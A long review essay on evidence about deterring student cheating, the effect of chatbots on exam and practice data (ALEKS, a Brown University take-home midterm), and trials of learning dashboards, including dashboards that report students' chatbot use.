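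Most trials in real exams have also found that pledges and reminders have no measurable effect. Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz (2022), in *Academic integrity in on-line exams*, studied a compulsory course with almost 500 students at a Spanish university, where the pandemic had turned the final into an unsupervised online exam. Students got the same problems in different orders and couldn't return to earlier ones. Students who got a problem later in the exam answered it correctly 7.7% more often and 18.1% faster than those who got it earlier. Tiredness or hurry might explain the faster answers but not the more accurate ones, so students who had already seen a problem probably passed on the answer.

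Halfway through, the university sent some students a reminder of its code of ethics. The reminder had no effect on cheating. By then many students would already have arranged to share answers, so the trial is weaker evidence about the effect of a reminder sent before the exam.

*Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomized trial in which college students who had to read and acknowledge an honesty statement scored about the same as those who didn't. Scores are a weak measure of the statement's effect on cheating, because it could reduce cheating without reducing scores. Students who cheat sometimes gain little from it, and in the first of the Indian exams they scored lower on average than honest students.

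Messages about honesty can still reduce cheating under some conditions. In *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) gave 1,232 online participants a timed anagram task with a reward and showed them either one of 45 supportive messages or no message. A typical message told participants that they could choose how to tackle the challenges. The share who cheated on every item fell from 33% without a message to 19% with one, and the share who never cheated rose from 53% to 63%. By subtraction, the share who cheated on only some items rose from 14% to 18%, so the messages may have led some participants to cheat less without stopping entirely.

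Messages based on quite different psychological theories had almost identical effects. Since the comparison group saw no message, nearly any friendly message might have worked. The stakes were also far lower than in a final exam.

Teaching the rules is more promising than asking students to endorse them. In the experiment reported in *Rational Ignorance in Education*, students in a randomly chosen half of the participating courses at a selective American college had to complete an anti-plagiarism tutorial. Across more than 1,200 papers, the tutorial substantially reduced plagiarism, especially among students with lower scores on the SAT, the college entrance test. Some of them may not have known how to cite a source, a problem that a threat would not have fixed.

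### Why a personal notice is more convincing

In the deterrence model, p combines two beliefs. Let d be the chance that the tool would catch the student if staff really used it, and w the student's confidence that staff do use it and act on the results. Then

p = w × d.

In another example with invented numbers, a student has the same gain of 10 and penalty of 60 as in the earlier example, and a moral cost of 6. The student thinks the tool would catch 40% of cheating but that there is only a 10% chance anyone checks.

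| | Confidence that staff act, w | Perceived chance of getting caught, p | Net gain, b − pF | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.6 | cheats |
| General notice | 0.15 | 0.06 | 6.4 | cheats |
| Personal notice after getting caught | 1.00 | 0.40 | −14 | stays honest |

A general notice can raise w only a little, because a school can send one whether or not it checks. A student who has cheated for a year without consequences has good reason to ignore it. An accurate personal notice shows that the school is checking, because the school couldn't send one otherwise.

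The model also explains why threatening harsher penalties often fails. If p is close to zero, doubling F adds almost nothing to pF. *Are Competition and Extrinsic Motivation Reliable Predictors of Academic Cheating?* reviews studies consistent with this. Students who thought detection was more likely cheated less, but several studies found no link between cheating and the expected severity of punishment. These findings are mostly correlations, and cheating successfully may itself lead students to think detection is unlikely.

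Fear may be only part of the explanation. A student who gets a personal notice may also feel ashamed, or may realise for the first time that the collaboration was against the rules. In an earlier experiment with an unsupervised online test, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues found that people's decision to cheat depended on both how likely they thought they were to get caught and how strongly the message conveyed that cheating is wrong. The trials of personal notices can't separate the effect of fearing detection from the effect of being told that cheating is wrong.

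Personal notices also have the advantage of not accusing the whole class. If suspicion lowers c, as crowding out predicts, a targeted notice spares most honest students that effect, except those who get one by mistake. Humbert and Lambin considered their evidence good enough for a warning but too weak for a punishment, and a school that sends warnings on such evidence will probably send some to innocent students.

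### Two programming courses without random assignment

Two teaching teams tried similar ideas on whole courses. Neither randomized students, so other changes could explain their results.

*Collaboration Versus Cheating* (Mason, Gavrilovska and Joyner, 2019) describes an online master's course in computer science at Georgia Tech that reused its projects each term. The team used MOSS, a program that measures code similarity, and counted a submission as plagiarised if at least 30% of it matched another. In spring 2016 they explained the rules more clearly in the syllabus and offered an amnesty. None of the suspects came forward, and the share of students flagged stayed between 13% and 15% for the next three terms.

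In summer 2017 the staff added a quiz on what counted as cheating, why it mattered and what the penalties were. In that term and the next three, the software flagged only 5% to 7% of students. Most students finished the quiz in less than 15 minutes, and the staff set it up in under an hour.

The timing makes it hard to credit the quiz alone. In the term before the quiz was introduced, the team contacted suspects soon after the first project and reported every case to the university. The share of submissions flagged fell from 8–12% on the parts of the first project to 3–4% on those of the second, which looks similar to Dench and Joyce's result. The team stopped this approach because each case took more than five hours of staff time. Mason and colleagues note that their enforcement was less strict once the quiz was in place, but students may still have heard about the earlier crackdown.

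Cohen, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Plagiarism deterrence for introductory programming*, showed students the results of plagiarism detection. Their system compared the code of 425 students at Drexel University each week and gave each student an independence score. It found the classmate with the most similar code, compared that similarity with the student's average similarity to everyone else, and calculated how unusual the result would be in a class where nobody copied. A low score means that such a close match would be rare among honest students, though it can still happen by chance. The score is not the probability that the student worked independently, although the researchers describe it that way.

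The students knew from the start of term that software was checking their work. They first saw scores in week six, after the midterm, when the team also gave seven students zero on that exam. None of the seven disputed it, and two confessed. Scores rose that week, then fell in week seven, when the assignment was harder and allowed fewer ways to write a solution. There was a great deal of cheating on the final exam.

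Even the one-week rise is doubtful evidence that students worked more honestly. Many students worried about their low scores, so the team advised them to write the same steps in less common ways, such as by using a different kind of loop. Students who followed that advice would get better scores without working any more independently, whether or not they had copied.

### Less cheating or better-hidden cheating

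Every result in this section depends on what the researchers could detect. Dench and Joyce's identifiers exposed copying between classmates but not help from outside the course. They would have counted a student on the watch list as a success whether the student stopped cheating or paid an outsider to do the work.

Humbert and Lambin found that some students turned to more sophisticated methods after the warning. To catch this, they had given students slightly different versions of the same exam question, so a student who copied a friend's answer, however thoroughly reworded, would give the right answer to the wrong version. Unless warned students were also better at spotting the differences, better disguises can't explain the whole fall in detected cheating. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues could trace many of the online workers who switched to a phone to visit the forbidden site, so switching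 devices probably doesn't explain their result either. In the exams, however, they couldn't trace visits to the decoy site from a second device.

Mason and colleagues also used code watermarks and tampering checks to look for better-hidden copying, and found no new cases. They could not detect students who hired someone to write a program from scratch.

A chatbot offers much the same service for little or no money. Most of the detection methods in these trials looked for work copied from a classmate or a website, whereas a chatbot can write a different answer for each student. Mukherjee and colleagues note that chatbot answers evade plagiarism checks and answer matching. The decoy website in the Indian exams caught students who searched for the questions online, but a student who pastes a question into a chatbot may never open such a site. Students would probably respond to a credible notice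 about AI use in much the same way, but schools mostly lack the kind of evidence that made the notices in these trials credible. A school that bases accusations on an unreliable AI detector will also send more notices to honest students, and others will learn that a notice doesn't prove much.

Some instructors use demonstrations to convince students that AI use can be detected. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) quotes one who showed students a Word document that looked blank, then dragged it into ChatGPT, which produced a full-page summary of the course syllabus. The instructor told the class that AI tools could leave traces in many ways. Such a demonstration may well raise students' perceived chance of being caught more than a line in a syllabus would, but the effect is unlikely to last if students keep using chatbots and nobody gets caught.

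The closest AI-era counterpart to a caught-cheating notice comes from *AIDetection* (2025), which has no comparison group. An instructor allowed students to use AI if they acknowledged it, but most ignored the condition. The instructor flagged essays with odd character codes and inconsistent style, surveyed students on when they had to acknowledge AI, and required those who had failed to do so to send an email listing the tools they had used. All the flagged students had used AI, and students acknowledged it correctly in later work. But the survey had also corrected their mistakes about the rules, as many had not realised that Grammarly's AI or Google's AI summaries counted. Students may have changed because they now understood the policy or because they knew that someone was checking.

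## Natural experiments in exam and study-platform data

Most of the trials of supervision and warnings took place before students could ask a chatbot for answers. Records from ordinary exams and study software cover the years since, and many more students. But supervision wasn't randomly assigned in these records, so researchers have to find a natural experiment, a comparison created by circumstance, and then work out what else differed between the groups.

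### Word problems and graph problems

The largest such study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), uses 3.2 million practice records from ALEKS, a mathematics teaching and testing program used by more than four million students a year. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover Grade 5 (about age 10) to college algebra. ALEKS added no AI tutor or AI hints after chatbots appeared, so any AI help came from outside the program.

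The researchers couldn't see whether a student had used a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem has no text to paste, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students started using chatbots for their practice, time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

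The regression measures that relative change. For each topic in each quarter of a year, it models the average time students spent, on a logarithmic scale, as

log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT, word problems only).

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. The quarter effect removes anything that sped up or slowed down every problem at once, such as a software change or a weaker year group. The remaining term, β, is the extra change in time on word problems each quarter, compared with graph problems.

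For college students β was −0.0284, which means a fall of 2.8% per quarter. Multiplying 2.8% by 11 quarters would give 30.8%, but that is too much, because each quarter's 2.8% comes off a smaller amount than the last. The correct sum is

e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1 = e^(−0.3124) − 1 ≈ −0.268,

or −26.9% with the unrounded coefficient. The same calculation gives the other results below. The last two rows come from a separate placement test, which colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take.

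| | Change per quarter | Change after 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, college | −2.8% | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| Practice, high school | −3.4% | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Practice, middle school | −0.9% | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Practice, Grade 5 | −0.1% | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Placement test, unsupervised | −1.1% | −11.6% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
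| Placement test, supervised | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.0% to +3.1% |

The 26.9% figure is the fitted line's value at the end of the period, not the average over the whole period. A model with a single lasting drop instead of a steady slope gives a fall of 10% in college and 14% in high school. But before ChatGPT, students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true falls by the end of the period were larger, at 36% and 37%.

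One statistical check did not support the declines in college and high-school practice time or in unsupervised test time. Rismanchian and colleagues think this method fails on data structured like theirs, and the other methods they tried gave strongly significant results.

### The same questions under supervision

The study's placement test data are the most relevant to monitoring. More than 400 American colleges use the test, and students take it either in a campus testing centre with a human proctor or remotely without supervision. The data include 4.5 million response times from supervised tests and 7.7 million from unsupervised ones. Students became faster at word problems only in the unsupervised tests.

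This is good evidence that students had not simply become more efficient, since they would then have been faster in the testing centre too. It also reverses the older pattern, in which unsupervised students took longer, probably because they were looking up answers. Howard (2020) compared exams taken without supervision, in a testing centre and under proctoring software, with more than 1,000 students in each group, and found that pattern even though average scores were similar.

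Colleges chose which tests to supervise instead of assigning supervision at random, so the two groups of students may have differed. This matters less than it would in a comparison of averages, because the researchers compared word problems with graph problems within each group. A difference between the groups could produce this result only if it changed over time and affected one kind of problem more than the other.

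### What happened to learning

Students who spend less time on a problem may have learned just as much, because a chatbot's clear explanation could have helped them understand it sooner. To test this, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at extra questions in the placement test that check whether students have retained what they learned. ALEKS normally chooses each question based on a student's earlier answers, but it assigns these extra ones at random, about one in every 30, so stronger and weaker students get the same mix.

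In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% over eleven quarters, relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If 60% of students once answered a question correctly, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 25% fall lowers the odds to 1.125, so about 53% would now answer correctly, a drop of about 7 percentage points.

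In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, which would raise the share of correct answers from the same 60% to about 74%. A college that looked only at its unsupervised results would conclude that students were getting better at word problems, even though its supervised results were getting worse.

The evidence for the supervised fall is much weaker than the evidence on time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the confidence interval for the fall runs from 2% to 44%. When the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, a result this large appeared 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

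Its cause is also uncertain. The researchers argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for supervised scores falling while unsupervised scores rose, but two separate causes could produce the same pattern. Students who reached college in 2024 or 2025 had some of their schooling during the pandemic. If that schooling hurt their skill at word problems more than at graph problems, supervised scores would have fallen even without AI, while chatbots would still have raised the unsupervised ones. There was no such fall before ChatGPT's release, which counts against this explanation, but the retention data go back only to mid-2020.

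A randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Rismanchian and colleagues, makes the AI explanation more plausible. Some high-school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. They did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. The trial did not test the effect of monitoring students' AI use.

The ALEKS researchers also could not tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got the answers wrong, because the practice records and the placement results come from different groups.

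Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company has an interest in attributing weaker learning to chatbots rather than to its own product. However, a finding that students now learn less while using ALEKS does little to promote the product, and other researchers can request the anonymised data.

### Would monitoring everyday study help?

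The study shows that students behave differently in a supervised test. Supervising the final test revealed their weaker knowledge but came too late to prevent it. The study didn't compare monitored and unmonitored practice, so it doesn't show that monitoring everyday study would restore the learning they lost.

A testing centre also puts a proctor in the room and makes a chatbot hard to reach. Software that records how students practise at home monitors them but leaves the chatbot within reach, so students might respond by making their work look genuine. If a teacher checked the time spent on each problem, a student could paste the question into a chatbot, leave the page open for five minutes and then enter the answer. The recorded time would return to normal, but the student would have learned no more than before.

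The age pattern is weak evidence that closer oversight helps. Time on word problems didn't change noticeably in Grade 5, where children do less work on their own. But ten-year-olds also have less access to chatbots and perhaps know less about how to use them, so their teachers' supervision may explain little of the pattern.

Rismanchian and colleagues would prefer schools to set more problems that a chatbot can't easily solve rather than supervise everything, since they expect the cost of supervision to fall hardest on poorer institutions. They acknowledge that this advice may not work for long, because newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser. A student whose AI system can move the points on a graph can avoid thinking about graph problems as well as word problems. Such systems would also undermine the study's method, because the gap between the two kinds of problem would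 shrink if students used AI on both.

### What unsupervised scores were worth before ChatGPT

Earlier comparisons of this kind disagreed about how much cheating mattered. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied 648 students in two online courses, some of whom took their exams before the courses introduced webcam supervision and others after. Topaz and Bahl (2026) report in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that average scores with the webcam were 18.6 points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Dendir and Maxwell attributed the difference to cheating but accepted that the stress of being on camera might explain some of it.

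The students before and after the change were different people, a common weakness in this research. Fendler, Beard and Godbey criticise most studies comparing supervised and unsupervised exams for their "after-the-fact" design or small samples. A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when it follows the same people. Hall, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring*, tracked 384 pharmacy students whose exams moved from in-room supervision to supervision by video call. First-year scores fell and second-year scores rose. The second-years had started a new part of their course at about the same time, which alone could have changed their scores.

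Chan and Ahn tested whether unsupervised online exams still ranked students accurately. In their spring 2020 data, from 18 courses at one American university, the correlation between students' in-person and online scores was 0.59 overall and positive in every course. In terms held entirely in person, the correlation between the two halves was 0.74, which is about the highest one could expect. The unsupervised exams were therefore somewhat worse at ranking students, but still useful.

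They also checked whether weak students had gained the most, which would be expected if those students had cheated more, and found no sign of it. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or, more probably, did little for students' scores. *Cheating on Unproctored Online Exams* supports the second possibility, because a warning about detection and harsh penalties cut cheating to 15% of students without changing exam performance. One reason may be that students who haven't followed the course don't know what to look up.

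Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, replied that Chan and Ahn's own supplementary data showed that online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. He thought widespread cheating was the simplest explanation. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, put the average gain at about 5% and offered other reasons for it. Five courses had switched to more multiple-choice questions, two had allowed notes and eight had given students much longer to take the exam.

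Both sides could be right, since cheating that helps everyone equally doesn't change the ranking. That was a defensible reason to keep unsupervised exams in 2020. In a summary of the research, Iowa State University (2023) wrote that students "don't have to be supervised during online exams".

Chatbots weaken that reasoning because they don't help everyone equally. Suppose four students would score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on their own. With a textbook they might score 55, 65, 75 and 85, and the exam would still rank them correctly. If all four hand in a chatbot's answers, they might all score 96, and the exam can't rank them. If only the weaker two do, they rank above the stronger two. Chatbots also remove the obstacle that used to limit cheating, because a student can paste in a question without understanding the course.

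Chan and Ahn acknowledged in their reply that it would be concerning if nearly all students scored around 90% online, and that the effect of ChatGPT was still unknown.

### The Brown University exam

Something close to that happened at Brown University in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, had never given a take-home midterm in his 34 years there. He offered one in his advanced welfare economics course to ease the pressure on students after a campus shooting killed two students the previous December. The rules forbade books and notes, but nobody supervised the exam, and students had eleven hours for a test he had designed to take two.

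The course usually had about 30 students, but enrolment reached 86 after Serrano announced the new format. The midterm average was 96 out of 100, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years on exams he considered easier. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) gives the median as 98%, with 40 perfect scores.

The exam papers also looked suspicious. Many students had proved one result with the same roundabout argument instead of the standard short, direct proof. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* that when Serrano and his teaching assistants put the exam into ChatGPT, it also produced an odd, convoluted solution. Some study partners had handed in almost identical papers with the same mistakes.

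Serrano then announced that the final would be held in person under supervision. If its results roughly matched the midterm's, the midterm would stand. Otherwise he would cancel the midterm and count the final for 80% of the grade. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 of the original 86 had used AI without permission.

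About 22 of the 27 students who left had scored 100 on the midterm. Cheating could explain this, but honest students with perfect scores also had a reason to leave. Under Serrano's rule, other students' cheating could cancel their midterm scores and make one exam count for nearly the whole grade.

### What a fall in scores can prove

Topaz and Bahl analysed the anonymised scores of the 59 students who finished. They point out that the fall in the average proves little, because too much changed between the two exams. Students had three hours instead of eleven, the final counted for more, and it may have been harder. Some may also have found an exam room more stressful after the shooting.

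Under most of these explanations, everyone's score should fall by roughly the same amount, so the best students on the midterm should still be among the best on the final. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which nobody cheated and found that the correlation between the two exams should be roughly 0.4 to 0.7. In the real class it was 0.06, with one student gaining 4 points and another falling from 100 to zero.

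To check whether the correlation of 0.06 could have arisen by chance, they shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. Shuffling breaks any link between a student's two results. In 95% of the shuffles the correlation fell between −0.25 and 0.26, so 0.06 is typical of random pairing. With only 59 students, this test would often miss a weak link, but more than 90% of the time it would detect a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

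A ceiling on midterm scores could also weaken the correlation, since 23 of the 59 students scored 100 and their scores don't show how they differed. The simulations allowed for this by capping scores at 100. They also removed 27 students from each class of 86 and matched both real averages. Topaz and Bahl then counted how many simulated classes had a correlation as low as Brown's and score changes that varied at least as much.

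| Simulated class | Average correlation | Classes that matched Brown's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every student's expected score falls by the same amount | 0.60 | 0 of 300 |
| Students' own falls vary widely (standard deviation 20 points) | 0.34 | 2 of 300 |
| The exams test partly related skills (correlation 0.5) | 0.33 | 2 of 300 |
| The exams test barely related skills (correlation 0.25) | 0.16 | 30 of 300 |
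| The exams test unrelated skills | 0.01 | 124 of 300 |

Stress, a harder paper or less time can therefore explain a lower average, but in the forms Topaz and Bahl modelled, they cannot explain why students' scores on the two exams were almost unrelated. One remaining explanation is that many midterm answers were not the students' own work. Another is that the final tested very different skills, which would produce the same scores without any cheating. The second seems unlikely, since one instructor wrote both exams for the same course and no public account describes the final as covering different material. But nobody has published the questions side by side. If the final had included new versions of several midterm questions, Serrano could have compared students' results on those questions alone.

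The scores also can't show how many students cheated, so they neither confirm nor refute Serrano's figure of at least 50. Nor can they distinguish AI use from collusion without AI. The shared roundabout proof is better evidence of AI use because it resembled ChatGPT's answer, although one student could have used the chatbot and passed the proof to friends.

The scores also can't show which students cheated. An honest student might have had a terrible day at the final, and a student who cheated on the midterm might have studied hard afterwards and done well. Topaz and Bahl refuse to calculate a probability of cheating for each student, because people would treat it as evidence against individuals. They think this kind of evidence better suits a remedy for the whole class. Serrano cancelled the midterm for everyone and lowered the pass mark to 40, but 19 of the 59 students still fell below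 it.

Brown's committee on generative AI has advised teachers to "de-emphasize punishment", according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026), even though three-quarters of the teaching staff it surveyed worried about cheating with AI. Other universities are changing their exams instead. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later.

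## Trials and reviews of learning dashboards

A learning dashboard can show students that they are learning little while they still have time to act on it, which a supervised final exam cannot. Designers also hope that students who see data about their own studying will plan better, persist longer and get better grades without a teacher watching them. Most dashboard trials predate chatbots, and the gains in grades were usually small.

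### From a logged event to a change in study habits

A dashboard works in four steps. The course website logs events, such as a student opening a quiz at 21:04 and submitting it at 21:10 with seven answers out of ten correct. Software turns these events into an indicator, such as "62% of this week's exercises complete". A display shows the indicator to the student, often as a bar or a dial. The student then has to act on it, for example by finishing the exercises by Friday.

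A dashboard can fail at every step. The website doesn't log reading on paper or a conversation with a chatbot on a phone. The indicator may be a poor measure of learning, since a student can complete 100% of the exercises by copying answers. The student may never open the display, or may see a low bar and not know what to change. *Learning analytics*, an Australian Catholic University guide for lecturers, warns against vague messages such as "engage more" and recommends specific feedback that students can act on.

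Unopened dashboards also complicate the trials. If a dashboard does nothing for students who ignore it, then

average effect of access = share of students who use it × effect on those who use it.

If a dashboard raises its users' scores by 5 points but only 40% of students use it, the average across all students rises by 2 points. Comparing users with non-users can overstate the benefit, because keen students are more likely to open a dashboard and would probably have done better anyway.

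### What the reviews found

*Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies and concluded there was no evidence that dashboards improve achievement. Of the 34 achievement results it classified, 14 were negligible, 12 small, 3 medium and 5 large. Two of the medium results and two of the large ones came from comparing students who used the dashboard more with those who used it less or not at all. In another study with a large effect, the comparison group worked with pen and paper, so the dashboard group also had teaching software that the comparison group lacked.

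The reviewers counted only nine randomized trials among the 38 studies. That number is uncertain because the review describes several studies as randomized in one place but not in another. The table below shows the trials labeled as randomized in the review's list of achievement results, except for one that measured only how much students thought they had learned.

| Participants | Outcome | Effect of the dashboard (d) |
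| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,188 | Pass rate | 0.09 |
| 556 | Course grade | 0.11 |
| 300 | Test before and after | 0.21 |
| 146 | Final exam | 0.02 |
| About 125 | Final exam | 0.28 and 0.14 (two dashboards) |
| 73, in two classes | Final exam | 0.07 and 0.04 |
| 72 | Final grade | 0.49 |
| 47 | Reading speed | −0.01 |
| 31 | Test before and after | 2.34 |

The two largest trials found very little effect. The very large effect in the last row comes from a study of 31 people in which the dashboard group learned to name more animals. Kaliisa and colleagues wrote that their review contained no well-powered controlled study with proper randomization. That seems too harsh a description of the trial with 3,188 participants, which was big enough to detect quite a small benefit.

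Dashboards looked better at getting students to participate. Five of the nine studies that measured participation found medium or large effects, on outcomes such as comments posted or days spent reading. But most of these studies were small, and in the trial of 3,188 people the number of quizzes submitted barely rose (d = 0.08). Evidence on persistence is limited and mixed. One study found slightly more time on task, while another found that students reported less effort and persistence after using a dashboard.

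Researchers have studied planning less. Kaliisa and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 56 studies that used learning data to support self-regulated learning. Fewer than half showed a positive effect on learning, and only four reported benefits for planning, carrying out the work and reflecting on it afterwards.

*A meta-analysis on the effect of learning analytics interventions* (Kokoç, Bütüner and Güler, 2025) is more recent and more encouraging. It combined 23 studies with 9,710 participants and found an average gain in academic performance of 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.49), or 3.6 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points. However, the results varied widely between studies, and the analysis covers every kind of intervention that uses learning data, not only dashboards.

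The kind of intervention seems to matter. According to ACU, Kokoç and colleagues found that text combined with charts worked better than charts alone. A second meta-analysis from 2025, by Liu and colleagues, found that automated feedback and messages from teachers did more than simply giving students information, which had no significant effect. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, thinks well-designed interventions tend to help, but warns that much of the published work lacks rigour or peer review.

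### Two larger trials

The 556-participant trial in the table took place in 2015, in a first-year Java programming course at a Dutch university of applied sciences. Half of the students, chosen at random, received a weekly email with a link to a personal dashboard. The dashboard showed their predicted grade, predicted chance of passing and progress through the online exercises, all alongside figures for the whole class.

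The exercises were optional that year. In the previous year, students who completed them all had averaged 6.8 out of 10 in the course, compared with 4.8 for the rest. Students with the dashboard did about 0.2 standard deviations better on the online work, but no better in the final exam. The earlier 2-point gap was probably due more to differences between the students than to the exercises.

In the two largest specialisations, software engineering students scored significantly higher in the exam with the dashboard, and game development students scored significantly lower. This could be chance, since researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find a difference somewhere. But a dashboard with no average effect could still harm some students. The trial also can't separate the dashboard's effect from that of the weekly email, which may have prompted students to practise even if they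 ignored the charts.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Learning Analytics Dashboards* (Ozturk, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial, with 26,753 students on a 17-week computing course at an online university in Türkiye. At the top of the course page, a randomly chosen half of the students saw a dashboard that summarised their activity and grades and gave them personalised feedback messages. These students logged in more often, used more of the learning materials and got higher final scores than the others.

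All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the effects were too small to matter much in practice. With more than 13,000 students in each group, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough to reach that level. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 0.6 points. A dashboard costs little per student once it is built, so even a gain that small might be worthwhile, but it would not make up for the losses that heavy chatbot use may cause.

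Students who had used more materials than average in the previous term increased their use by about 2.6 items more than their classmates, so the dashboard widened the gap between heavy and light users. Women and older students also responded more strongly. Students with weak previous grades benefited more overall, but their use of materials rose no more than that of stronger students, so the extra benefit must have been in their final grades.

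### Comparison with classmates

Many dashboards show students the class average to encourage those who are behind to catch up, though some students will always be below average however hard the class works. A student who has done 45% of the exercises when the average is 60% may work harder or decide that the course is hopeless. A student at 75% may feel encouraged or ease off.

In one study in Kaliisa and colleagues' review, students saw their activity on the course website next to the class average and the activity of the most engaged students. Students who saw this display used the website and its discussion board far more than a comparison group did (d = 0.82 and 0.92). But the study had only 86 students, and the researchers did not assign them to groups at random. Visits are also a poor measure of whether this kind of display works, because students can improve their position just by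 clicking more.

Another study, with 238 students, examined how such comparisons affect self-esteem. Self-esteem differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between students who saw that they were more engaged than their classmates and those who saw that they were less engaged. Predicted grades may have a similar drawback. In the trial of about 125 students, a dashboard with predictions left students less motivated by grades and other rewards (d = −0.35) and did not significantly improve their exam results. Caring less about grades could be healthy, but it is not the effect that designers intend when they display predicted grades.

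Weaker students may see more of these comparisons. Ozturk and colleagues cite one study in which low-achieving students used a dashboard and checked their class standing more often. In another, high achievers who used a dashboard frequently were less satisfied with it. The gains for weaker students in the Turkish trial show that a dashboard can help them, but they also received feedback messages, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of comparison alone.

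Chatbots could make class averages misleading. If many students paste their exercises into a chatbot, the dashboard will show a class that works quickly and makes few mistakes. A student who does the exercises without help will seem to be falling behind, and may decide to catch up by using a chatbot too.

### Displays for students and displays for teachers

Nearly four in five of the studies in Kaliisa and colleagues' review tested dashboards meant only for students. If students believe that nobody else can see the data, such a dashboard doesn't change how likely they think they are to get caught. A dashboard for teachers may make students think getting caught is more likely, and it also alerts someone who can help.

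That help may explain most of the benefit. In a study of 70 students, grades on the activity were better after a dashboard told the teacher who needed help (d = 0.72). The reviewers point out that this mostly measures what the teacher did next. In a different study of 813 students, more students took part when teachers used a display to run group work (d = 0.53), but students' sense of how much they had learned barely improved (d = 0.10). Evidence on teacher displays of AI use is at an earlier stage. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a prototype that summarises students' chats without showing the full logs, but its small evaluation collected only opinions.

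### Showing students how they use AI

In *Can theory-driven learning analytics dashboard enhance human-AI collaboration in writing learning?*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested a dashboard that reports on a student's conversations with a chatbot, with 52 postgraduates at a Chinese university. Two classes with the same lecturer spent 100 minutes reading a research paper and writing an abstract for it with a chatbot's help. The chatbot refused any question longer than 30 words, and the writing program blocked pasting.

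One class also had a dashboard. Students used it to set goals for their abstract, see which parts were complete and compare the result with their goals. An AI model scored each student's last five questions to the chatbot from 0 to 100 on qualities such as focus and independent thinking. A student might notice from a low score for independent thinking that the chatbot was supplying all the ideas.

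The researchers measured outcomes as well as opinions. On a 20-question test of writing knowledge, the dashboard class rose from 81.4% to 90.0%, a gain of nearly two questions, and the other class rose from 80.1% to 82.7%, a gain of about half a question. The dashboard class also asked the chatbot for more judgements, such as how good an abstract was, while the other class asked more for facts and methods. However, students who know that software is scoring their questions may word them to get a higher score.

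The dashboard class also reported more test anxiety (5.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale). A running score can make students nervous even when nobody else is watching.

None of this is strong evidence. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual students, and the session lasted an afternoon or less. They can't tell whether the scores for questions helped or whether the goals and progress display produced the whole effect. The paper also has errors. It reports that the dashboard increased mental load, but its averages for mental load are identical to those for self-confidence, which suggests a copying mistake. The questionnaire statistics seem to come from about 36 students, not 52.

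In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026) of Delft University of Technology tried a conversation instead of a dashboard. They worked with 18 students in a programming class at a Dutch high school. The students had a chatbot beside their code that was instructed to guide them without giving them solutions. For the first six weeks, the students used it as they liked. Almost a fifth of their messages were questions copied from the assignment.

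Students who made a larger share of executive requests in their messages tended to have lower midterm grades, with a correlation of −0.85. The share of instrumental requests had no such link with grades. The researchers then explained the difference between the two kinds of request to the class, and a researcher met with each student to review that student's pattern of messages.

The share of executive requests fell significantly among the 14 students with data from both periods. In the first period, these students often hit an error, asked the chatbot for a fix and pasted in its code. In the second, they more often got their code to run before asking a question. The average grade rose from 7.28 out of 10 on the midterm to 7.56 on the final exam, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.083).

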